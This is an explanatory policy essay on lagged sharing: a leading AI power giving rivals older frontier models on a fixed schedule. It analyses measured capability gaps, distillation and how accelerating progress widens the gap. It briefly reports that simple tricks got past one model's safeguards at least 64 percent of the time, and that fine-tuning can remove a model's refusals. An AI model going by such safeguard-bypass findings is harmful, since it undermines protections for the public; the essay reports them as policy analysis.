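# Sharing previous-generation AI models with a fixed lag to cap the capability gap

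## What lagged sharing is and which choices define an offer

Lagged sharing is an idea in AI policy in which the country or company with the strongest AI models would give its older models to a rival on a fixed schedule. In the simplest version, the leader would give the follower each of its frontier models after a fixed lag, such as twelve months from deployment, when it opens the model to users. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Developers replace their best models so often that the leader would almost always have a better one by the time it shared a model, so the follower would receive a previous-generation model.

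The leader's aim would be to limit how far behind the follower can fall. Without a promise to share, the follower has to guess whether next year it will be six months behind or hopelessly behind. With a one-year lag, a follower that believes the promise can count on having at least last year's model, while the leader keeps a year's head start that it can sell, use for safety work, or simply feel secure in having. The leader would hope that this gives its rival less reason to race recklessly, steal models or attack the datacentres that produce them. No government is publicly known to have made a full offer of this kind. The nearest real cases are companies that published older models and American sales of older AI chips to China, so much of the argument has to rely on analogy and simple theoretical models.

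### Models, weights and copies

An AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model. They run enormous quantities of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the numbers at each step to improve its predictions, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The finished numbers are the model's weights. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, defines weights as the learned parameters that determine how a model processes information. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

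Most leading American companies keep their models' weights to themselves. Users send requests to the company's servers and get answers back, and the company can log or refuse a request or close the account. Other developers make an open-weight release, publishing the weights for anyone to download. A developer can also make a targeted transfer, giving the weights only to named recipients, such as one government.

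Holding a model's weights is worth much more than using it through the developer's servers. The holder can fine-tune the model (continue its training on a smaller set of chosen data) to teach it new skills or remove its refusals. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* notes that this is "sometimes" possible "with trivial ease", and that a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release may find the model impossible to withdraw. Files can be copied perfectly and nearly for free, and nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. A leader could therefore stop future deliveries but never undo a past one, which makes each delivery a real loss for the leader and something the follower can rely on.

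Even when a model's weights are private, other developers can copy some of its capabilities through distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger model's outputs. This takes only ordinary access to the servers. CFR's *The latest in U.S.-China AI competition* reports that the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its K3 model partly this way.

K3 also shows that a model's weights are of limited use without the chips to run them. Anyone may download it for free, but it is too large for a laptop and needs advanced chips in a datacentre, almost all of them from American firms. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that copying a model costs nothing, but a country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival can run 10,000 times fewer copies. A follower could therefore be exactly twelve months behind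 in models but much further behind in what it can do with them.

### The fear behind the offer

A year's lag may matter more in AI than in most industries because AI models help to do AI research, so a developer with better models may also improve them faster and widen its lead. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that those who fall behind could find it practically impossible to catch up for as long as such growth continued. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, writes that if capabilities rise steeply enough, a small initial lead "can very quickly blow up into an overwhelming advantage."

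The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to get one's way across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could deliver this. A leader would have to reduce the harm a nuclear-armed rival could do in retaliation to a tolerable level, which would require several demanding technical feats at once. But a rival's officials may act before the leader gets there if they find the prospect plausible enough.

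Those that fall behind might cut corners on safety to keep up, or steal the leader's weights. Goldstein and Salib add that a country that falls behind in the middle of the race has a strong incentive to launch a preventive attack, as its last chance to avoid permanent inferiority. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) include this danger in one of their four scenarios for the coming years, where states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They rate the risk of war in that scenario as high. Patell and Guest surveyed analysts' views on how likely an attack is and found estimates at both extremes. No country has yet faced this choice, so these claims rest on reasoning about incentives.

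These are all reactions to a lead with no visible end. Lagged sharing would keep the lead but limit its size, which might appeal to a leader who would never agree to parity. The scheme therefore depends on the length of the lag. A one-year lag, for example, would reassure nobody if a year's lead is already decisive, and it would give the follower nothing if the follower would be within a year anyway.

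Many people in the leading country would reject the premise. Anthropic, a leading American developer, argued in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese government because AI may soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power. On that view, the follower's fear is a downside of winning, and sharing models makes winning harder.

### The choices inside an offer

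Two leaders could both promise to share "each of our frontier models, twelve months after we deploy it" and mean quite different things.

Take what the leader hands over. The weights alone give the follower a working model of last year's quality. The training code, the data and the methods would also show it how to build the next one, and might be worth more in the long run. A leader could equally offer something less than weights. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe chips that would let a foreign state run a model privately and irrevocably, with no power to modify it, copy it onward or remove its safeguards. (Nobody has yet built chips secure enough for this.)

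The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes nearly the reverse of lagged sharing. Under its *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026), the United States and China would publish almost all algorithms immediately and keep the weights locked in secure datacentres, since leaked weights would speed up secret projects and help criminals. The group argues that nobody in a race would sacrifice much for an algorithmic advantage that every competitor will see straight away. It also doubts that methods can stay secret. Its very rough guess is that about 14 percent of algorithmic progress would leak even if researchers worked sealed inside the datacentre. If that is right, a follower's position would depend on leaked methods as well as shared models.

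The choice of recipient affects what the leader can ask in return. A named government can sign an agreement, accept inspections and lose future deliveries if it cheats, but the public can't, so an open-weight release is close to a gift. It also reaches terrorists. A targeted transfer avoids both problems but creates resentment among the countries left out.

An offer also depends on when the lag starts. Suppose the leader finishes training a model in January, uses it internally until May and then deploys it. If a one-year lag starts at deployment, the follower gets the weights sixteen months after the leader's own researchers began working with the model, and those researchers' progress is what the follower fears. A leader that kept its best model for internal research would never have to share it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI firms that might agree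 to slow down, includes this delay between internal and public capabilities. In its model, a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. The model concerns slowdowns between firms and does not directly cover sharing, but the temptation seems the same. Starting the lag when training ends would close the loophole if the follower could learn that date.

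A lag is easy to measure in months but harder to measure in generations, because there is no agreed definition of a generation and developers decide what to call a new one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models in early 2025, and how OpenAI and Anthropic released significantly better ones months later. "One generation behind" could have meant a few months in that year and could mean a different length of time in another year.

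Underneath is a distinction between time and ability, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) states exactly. If $F(t)$ is the capability of the leader's best model at time $t$ and $F_B(t)$ that of the follower's, the capability gap is

$$G(t) = F(t) - F_B(t),$$

while the calendar lag is the time that has passed since the leader stood where the follower stands now, or the value of $L$ for which $F(t-L) = F_B(t)$. A promise of twelve months fixes something about $L$. What the follower fears is $G$, and the two can come apart when progress speeds up.

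The agreed lag also differs from the follower's unaided and effective lags. The unaided lag is how far behind the follower would be without the offer, relying on its own research, theft and distillation. The effective lag is how far behind it actually is after its engineers have improved the model they received, which should be less than the agreed lag if the engineers are competent.

A leader might attach conditions to sharing. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists, among the motives for sharing AI abroad, making access depend on a country adopting common safety standards. A more demanding offer would ask the follower to stop certain kinds of development or to stop stealing weights. Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) sketches such a trade, with specialised defensive models given in exchange. It also points out that states expecting to be rewarded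 for slowing down have a reason to speed up beforehand to improve their bargaining position. A leader that set no conditions would be betting that reassurance alone justifies sharing.

Finally, whoever makes the offer must be able to keep it. In the United States, companies own the models, and Justen concedes that the government may end up with little more than extra tax revenue to bargain with. A company can promise to release its old models, but the government may then forbid it. The newsletter Interconnects predicted in July 2026 that the most likely government action was to ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models meaningfully above roughly the level of GPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. If the company, the regulator and the next administration can each cancel an offer, it is only as firm as the least committed of them. Even if both sides want the promise kept when they make it, the leader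 may later have good reason to break it, which theorists call a commitment problem.

### Where the idea appears in print

Very little work directly proposes sharing models with a rival at a fixed lag. Closely related proposals each specify only some of the choices above.

Aarne and Petrie come closest to the purpose of lagged sharing. They describe two kinds of assurance that states could give one another about AI. A balance of power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead in overall AI capability. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead but assures the others that it will not use its AI to threaten their sovereignty, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents. They list shared access to leading models as one of seven ways to provide a balance of power guarantee, along with caps on computing power, mutual vetoes and a joint international project. They do not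 mention delaying that access. They think the leader would more likely share because of expectations and outside pressure than because chips enforced it, and that it could charge a reasonable market price.

Leaders, they argue, would vastly prefer to give sovereignty guarantees, since these require them to give up much less. A follower that accepts one would already be at a massive technological and economic disadvantage by the time some unforeseen technology threatened its deterrent, so it does better to press for a balance of power guarantee early, while it still has leverage. Lagged sharing is a weaker form of balance of power guarantee, because it keeps the follower permanently behind the leader. It is unclear whether a follower with leverage would settle for that.

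*The IAEA Solution*, a formal model of technology races that was in draft by July 2022, is an earlier source of the idea. In it, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange. The laggard can resume racing if the leader reneges, which sustains the bargain in cases where a simple promise of payment would not be credible. When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The leader in this model shares knowledge as it goes, rather than sharing old models on a schedule.

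Justen comes closest to proposing a lag schedule. One of the nine ways Justen lists to adjust how much AI the United States shares abroad is to choose the model's generation, and Justen suggests sharing models one to three generations behind the best. The purpose, though, is to share benefits without giving up the American lead. Justen treats handing over frontier weights as a more serious step, "power-sharing", because it changes the relative strength of giver and receiver.

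Fixed delays also appear elsewhere for reasons other than calming a rival. The forum post *Thoughts on open source AI* describes a hypothetical world in which the best open model is always two years behind the best proprietary one, so that society has time to prepare for what the open model can do. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring developers to release a much smaller analog of each frontier model after a specified lag, to support safety oversight.

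Goldstein and Salib considered sharing between rivals with no lag and called it naive, because nothing would stop a country from secretly building a better model and sharing an inferior one. They propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory instead. Their objection also applies to delayed sharing and may be stronger there, since a follower who expects an old model has less reason to be suspicious of a mediocre one.

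## How far behind rivals already are, and when an offer adds anything

An old model is worth receiving only if the follower has nothing as good already. Suppose the leader promises to share each model $L$ months after deploying it, and the follower would reach the same level by itself $U$ months after that deployment. The follower will use whichever model is better, so under the offer it trails by

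$$\min(L, U)$$

months, leaving aside anything its engineers add to the shared model. The offer binds, meaning that it changes the follower's position, only when $L < U$: the promised lag must be shorter than the unaided lag. A twelve-month promise to a rival that trails by four months delivers models that the rival matched eight months earlier.

### The latest measurements

Whether an offer adds anything then depends on $U$. Most estimates compare the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, with the best closed models, which are American.

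Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly stronger. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

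Epoch's scores allow a worked test of the binding condition. Imagine that the leading American companies had long ago promised to share every model after a fixed lag, and that the date is 28 May 2026. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scores 151.6 on the index and can stand for the follower's own best effort. GPT-5.5 Pro leads with 159.4. The value of the promise depends on its length:

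| Promised lag | Strongest model shared by 28 May 2026 | Index score | Compared with Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | OpenAI's o3 | 147.3 | 4.3 points lower |
| 6 months | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 1.9 points higher |
| 3 months | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 5.0 points higher |

Sharing models after twelve months adds nothing, since nobody with Kimi K2.6 would switch to o3. Sharing them after three months would shrink the follower's gap from nearly 8 points to under 3. A six-month lag makes little difference, because 1.9 points is well within the index's margin of error.

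*The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) uses a more tangible scale, based on estimates by the evaluator METR of the longest task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. It fits trends to METR's data and puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones in September. On its fit, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling. Since $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

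Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This projection is weak because Mozilla describes its fit as a simplified reproduction and finds that the gap "resets every release cycle".

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had beaten it, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, then drops again. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, gave a range of two to five months in its autumn report. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, 2026), that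 range is the time between closed and open models reaching similar scores on a composite ranking called AI World.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a much higher figure in May 2026. It compared countries rather than open and closed models, and found that the best public American models tend to lead the best public Chinese ones by roughly eight months. Its method comes from the psychology of exams. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question, and assumes that model $i$ solves task $j$ with probability

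$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting all the results at once gives every model an ability score, and CAISI can then see when American models passed a given level. On its scale 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times the odds of solving a given task.

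### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails American models run from two months to eight. CAISI notes that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looks about as capable as American models from two months before. DeepSeek acknowledges a lag of about three to six months in its technical paper, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. In CAISI's own tests, the model was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

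The choice of tests explains much of this. V4 Pro solved 74 percent of SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, against 81 percent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and that its own estimate may therefore be too low. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked those that favoured American models.

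The estimated lag also depends on the statistical rule used. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the data, which is a generous standard. When Epoch requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the estimate rises from four months to six. So six to eight months is a better guess than four for a rival's lag on unfamiliar work in the first half of 2026. Chinese models released since then may have shortened the lag, but nobody has repeated CAISI's general test on them.

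No estimate comes near twelve months, though, so by any of them, offering models with a one-year lag would not narrow the gap today. A lag of about six months might or might not narrow it.

A single figure also hides large differences between skills, as Lambert (2026) complains in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. Mozilla found that open models matched or beat closed ones at building websites, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 kept a clear lead in professional knowledge work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

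The two governments care most about cyberattack skill, where the lag is also longer than average. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the long attacks. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. A month after GLM-5.2, Moonshot's K3 scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American test where leading US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's next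 model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

These differences make it awkward to choose a lag. If followers are four months behind in general ability, as Epoch estimates, a model shared after five months would add almost nothing there, but it would narrow the gap in cyber, where followers are more than five months behind. The leader would be sharing a whole model, but the follower would mainly gain hacking ability.

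### What keeps the lag short

Followers stay close partly because researchers publish their work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. The analysis notes that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent model of that kind, o1-preview, that September, and an open model matched it eight and a half months later. In the next cycle, centred on models that carry out long tasks by themselves, Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six.

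These times measure how long rivals took to match the first strong model of a new kind. The leader has usually released a newer model by then, so rivals can catch up faster without getting closer to the newest model. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months (January 2023 to October 2025) to four months (early 2026).

A developer that trails can also download the best open-weight model and build on it, as American companies do with Chinese models. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), reports Hugging Face's finding that most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American developers released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, by fine-tuning or other means. Any country with enough chips can do the same. So as long as developers keep publishing, the lag of the best open model is an upper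 limit on how far behind any follower would be without an offer. With Kimi K3.1 Pro free to download, an American offer with a twelve-month lag would be as redundant for Brazil or India as it is for China.

Distillation is the most contested route. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to their joint advisory, the companies sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and collected billions of tokens (fragments of text) in reply. They allegedly hid their location by using resellers and a grey market of proxy services, and spread the requests over many providers so that no single one would notice. The agencies say some also tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning. They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they call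 these campaigns the core of the companies' strategy and argue that the copying considerably shortens development.

How much distillation contributes is disputed. Cloutier and colleagues attribute less of rivals' progress to it than the agencies do. They say rivals catch up mainly by figuring out an advance and reproducing it, and that distillation makes secrets even harder to keep.

Distillation needs access to the stronger model, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards at least 64 percent of the time. Restricting access to Mythos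 Preview had gained a few months. Z.ai may still have distilled other American models, which would have taught GLM-5.3 general programming skills that carry over to hacking. The case suggests that a follower can catch up without copying the model that got there first, but it doesn't show how well Z.ai would have done without distillation.

The answer matters for a sharing offer because a leader can do more about distillation than about published research. If distillation is the main reason for the short lag and American companies managed to block it, $U$ would rise, and a twelve-month offer that adds nothing now might start to bind. The leader would then be giving back, on its own terms, part of what it had taken away, and the follower would probably see the offer that way.

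### An offer as insurance

The lag could also lengthen if Chinese companies stop publishing their weights. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the gap may already be widening because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. A follower worried about falling further behind might value an offer even if it would gain nothing from it today.

Suppose the follower's officials put an 80 percent chance on staying four months behind and a 20 percent chance on falling to twenty-four. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.) Their expected lag is $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 24 = 8$ months. A believable twelve-month promise leaves the likely case unchanged but halves the worst case, which brings the expected lag down to $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 12 = 5.6$ months. This serves the purpose of lagged sharing much better than handing over a useful model this year,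 because the fear behind a race is that the leader's advantage will grow without limit. The leader would give up none of its advantage until the follower fell more than a year behind. That makes the promise easy to make, but the leader would have to start giving up some of its lead just when that lead had become most valuable.

### Unreleased models

All these measurements have a serious weakness because they cover only models that the public can use or that developers have announced with enough test results. Leading companies hold back stronger ones for safety testing or commercial reasons. Epoch gives this as a second reason its estimate may be too low, and Raschka gives the same warning.

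Leading developers can hold a finished model for months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They also estimate that Anthropic had Mythos for about 114 days before it released Claude Fable to the public, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. Followers hold models back too, but perhaps for less time, since Chinese developers may spend less on safety testing. If a follower released its models as soon as they were trained, a public lag of four months plus a hidden lag of nearly four would put it almost eight months behind the leader's internal models.

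A hidden delay before deployment does not affect the binding condition if both lags run from deployment, because it adds the same number of months to each. If the promised lag runs from the end of training, the delay can decide whether the offer adds anything. Suppose the leader finishes a model on 1 January and deploys it on 1 May, and the follower would match it unaided four months after deployment, on 1 September. If the leader promises to share six months after deployment, the follower would get the model on 1 November, two months too late to help. If the leader promises to share six months after training, the follower would get it on 1 July, two months before matching it unaided. A follower that does not know when training ended can't tell how much the second promise is worth.

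## Why a fixed time lag does not fix the capability gap

A fixed lag determines how old the follower's model will be, but the capability gap depends on how much the leader's models improve during that time. The leader's progress may speed up after both sides agree on the lag, which would widen the gap.

### The arithmetic of a steady pace

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every $T$ months, so that its best model at time $t$ has capability

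$$F(t) = F_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}.$$

If the offer binds and the follower adds nothing of its own, the follower has the model that the leader had $L$ months ago. The ratio between them is

$$R = \frac{F(t)}{F(t-L)} = 2^{L/T}.$$

The date cancels out, so a fixed lag does produce a fixed ratio for as long as the doubling time stays the same.

With Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months for task length, the present lag of about 4.4 months gives the ratio of 1.74 worked out earlier, and a 12-month lag gives $2^{12/5.5}$, or about 4.5. At that ratio, the follower's model can handle tasks of a little over two hours when the leader's can handle ten-hour tasks. If task length doubled every two months instead, a 12-month lag would give a ratio of $2^6 = 64$, and the follower's model could handle about nine minutes of work when the leader's could handle ten hours.

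Turning the formula round gives the lag that a chosen ratio requires:

$$L = T \log_2 R.$$

To hold the ratio at 4.5 while the doubling time falls from 5.5 months to 2, the leader would have to cut the lag from 12 months to about 4.4. A change in pace has such a large effect because the doubling time is in the exponent, so halving it raises the ratio from 4.5 to its square, roughly 20.

Published estimates of the doubling time already differ by a factor of two, though nobody has measured one of two months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an update to METR's task-length data, notes that METR first put the doubling time at seven months and that the trend for recent models is nearer 3.5. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that two of them had cut their estimates from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

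| Doubling time | Ratio after a 12-month lag | Lag that keeps the ratio at about 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 | 15.3 months |
| 5.5 months | 4.5 | 12 months |
| 4 months | 8 | 8.7 months |
| 3.5 months | 10.8 | 7.6 months |
| 2 months | 64 | 4.4 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different sets of models and different versions of METR's test, but knowing this hardly helps a negotiator. Two governments that agreed on a 12-month lag, believing that capability doubles every seven months, would expect a capability ratio of 3.3. If capability actually doubled every 3.5 months, the ratio would be more than 10.

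### Growth that feeds on itself

A constant doubling time may be the wrong assumption altogether. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, the growth rate rises along with capability. In the simplest version the rate is proportional to capability, so $dF/dt = cF^2$ for some constant $c$, and the solution is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{c\,(t^* - t)},$$

which shoots upward as $t$ approaches a particular date $t^*$. Real capability can't become infinite, so the formula must fail somewhere before that date. Until it fails, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the ratio between the leader's model and one $L$ months older is

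$$R = 1 + \frac{L}{t^* - t}.$$

With a 12-month lag, the ratio is 1.5 when 24 months remain before $t^*$, 3 when 6 months remain and 13 when 1 month remains.

A follower should worry more about when the gap grows than about its final size. For a year and a half after signing, the arrangement would look mild because the follower would trail by less than it does in many industries. Nearly all the damage would come in the last six months, after the leader had delivered every model on time for 18 months. Keeping the ratio at 3 throughout would require the lag to shrink as $2(t^* - t)$, from 12 months when 6 months remain to 2 months when 1 month remains.

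These figures are illustrations, and a ratio between test scores need not match a ratio in power. In one of METR's *Notes*, researchers found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that pass the automatic tests. A model that completes longer tasks in tests may therefore be less useful than its score suggests. But a ratio of 1.5 could also matter enormously if the leader's model can break into a well-defended network without help and the follower's narrowly fails. The number of chips each side has can outweigh either effect.

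### Whether progress is speeding up

Which formula to worry about depends on how the pace of AI progress is changing. By most measures, that pace rose in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that growth in the task lengths METR measures sped up by 40 percent that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers during training.

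Even so, whether progress appears to be accelerating can depend on the test. Epoch AI examined four measures for acceleration and found none in the one based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of work.

The evidence from 2026 is more dramatic but harder for outsiders to check. METR sent a small team to study Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the team found that capability at Anthropic, measured on an internal version of Epoch's index, had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. The team judged that AI assistance now explains most of the speed-up, tentatively about 80 percent. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding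 Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, that it falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models, and that Anthropic had the right to redact the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

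That range produces very different ratios because the factor is in the exponent. With a 12-month lag and an initial doubling time of 5.5 months, the ratio would be 5.3 if the pace rose by a factor of 1.1, 8.3 for a factor of 1.4, roughly 20 for a factor of 2, and 80 for a factor of 2.9. These factors come from METR and describe an index, so applying them to task lengths is an assumption.

A second body of evidence comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about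 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining and then fixed the problem. On this account, one model around March 2026 incorporated two years of ordinary research, and the company caught up on scale soon afterwards. If so, the steep line reflects a backlog clearing and should flatten. That seems a serious possibility, since the new slope is based on less than a year of releases from one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI concedes it tested on only a small amount of text.

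The two sides of a sharing agreement could renegotiate the lag once if a single jump in pace changed $T$, but if each speed-up led to another, any fixed lag would eventually be too long.

Cotra's argument for compounding starts by estimating how much AI must already be helping Anthropic's researchers. Capability depends on both computing power and methods, so doubling the overall pace through methods alone requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must rise by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because easy ideas run out faster when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. The next models should multiply labour further, which would bring their successors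 sooner.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts much of this but stops short of the conclusion. The pace of research has doubled with no sign yet of a shortage of computing power, which rules out the strongest claims that a shortage must hold research back. A shortage could still slow research later, and some advances may only show up in training runs too large for anyone to attempt yet. Davidson considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that this would lead to runaway progress.

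According to the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, there were two separate speedups: OpenAI's frontier scores began rising faster in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled and then held steady. If AI assistance had compounded on top of the 2024 speedup, the industry's pace should by now be about four times the original, and it isn't. The later speedup may only mean that Anthropic shifted to large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. METR's reasons for crediting AI assistance are redacted from its report, so outsiders can't settle the point. The public evidence that progress has sped up is much stronger than the public evidence that it keeps accelerating.

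Forecasters who had METR's conclusions to work with disagree too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimate that AI assistance is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their own model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4 percent, even on its most aggressive settings. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it as AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and lose every human researcher than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Extrapolating the recent trend in a straight line gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its assumptions. Extrapolating staff reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The forecast relies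 heavily on METR's report, so it adds little independent evidence.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a November debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower change, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040.

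A leader that promised in December 2026 to share each new model after 12 months would hand over its December 2026 model in December 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the leader would have automated its own research by then, and the follower would get a model from before that happened. Even if Erdil is right, there is a one in five chance of something like it within a couple of years, which is high for anyone drafting an agreement.

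### Three ways to write the schedule

Instead of a lag in months, negotiators could use a one-generation lag, under which the leader hands over each model on the day it releases the successor. They could also cap the measured capability gap, and the leader would hand over whatever keeps the follower's best model within a set distance of the leader's. The table compares both options with a 12-month lag, assuming the leader releases a new model every four months.

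| Schedule | Ratio if capability doubles every 5.5 months | Ratio if it doubles every 2 months | Easiest way for the leader to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag of 12 months | 4.5 | 64 | Deploy late, or only inside the company |
| One-generation lag | 1.7 to 2.7 | 4 to 16 | Stretch or rename a generation |
| Gap cap at a ratio of 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5, with a lag of 4.4 months | Choose the tests |

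Anyone can check a calendar lag against the dates, but the leader can delay the event that starts the clock. If the leader keeps a finished model to itself for $D$ months before deploying it, the real ratio is $2^{(L+D)/T}$. A four-month delay raises the ratio from 4.5 to 7.5 at a doubling time of 5.5 months, and from 64 to 256 at a doubling time of two months. The leader could also never release a model, and Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss figures already include an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2, its newest release.

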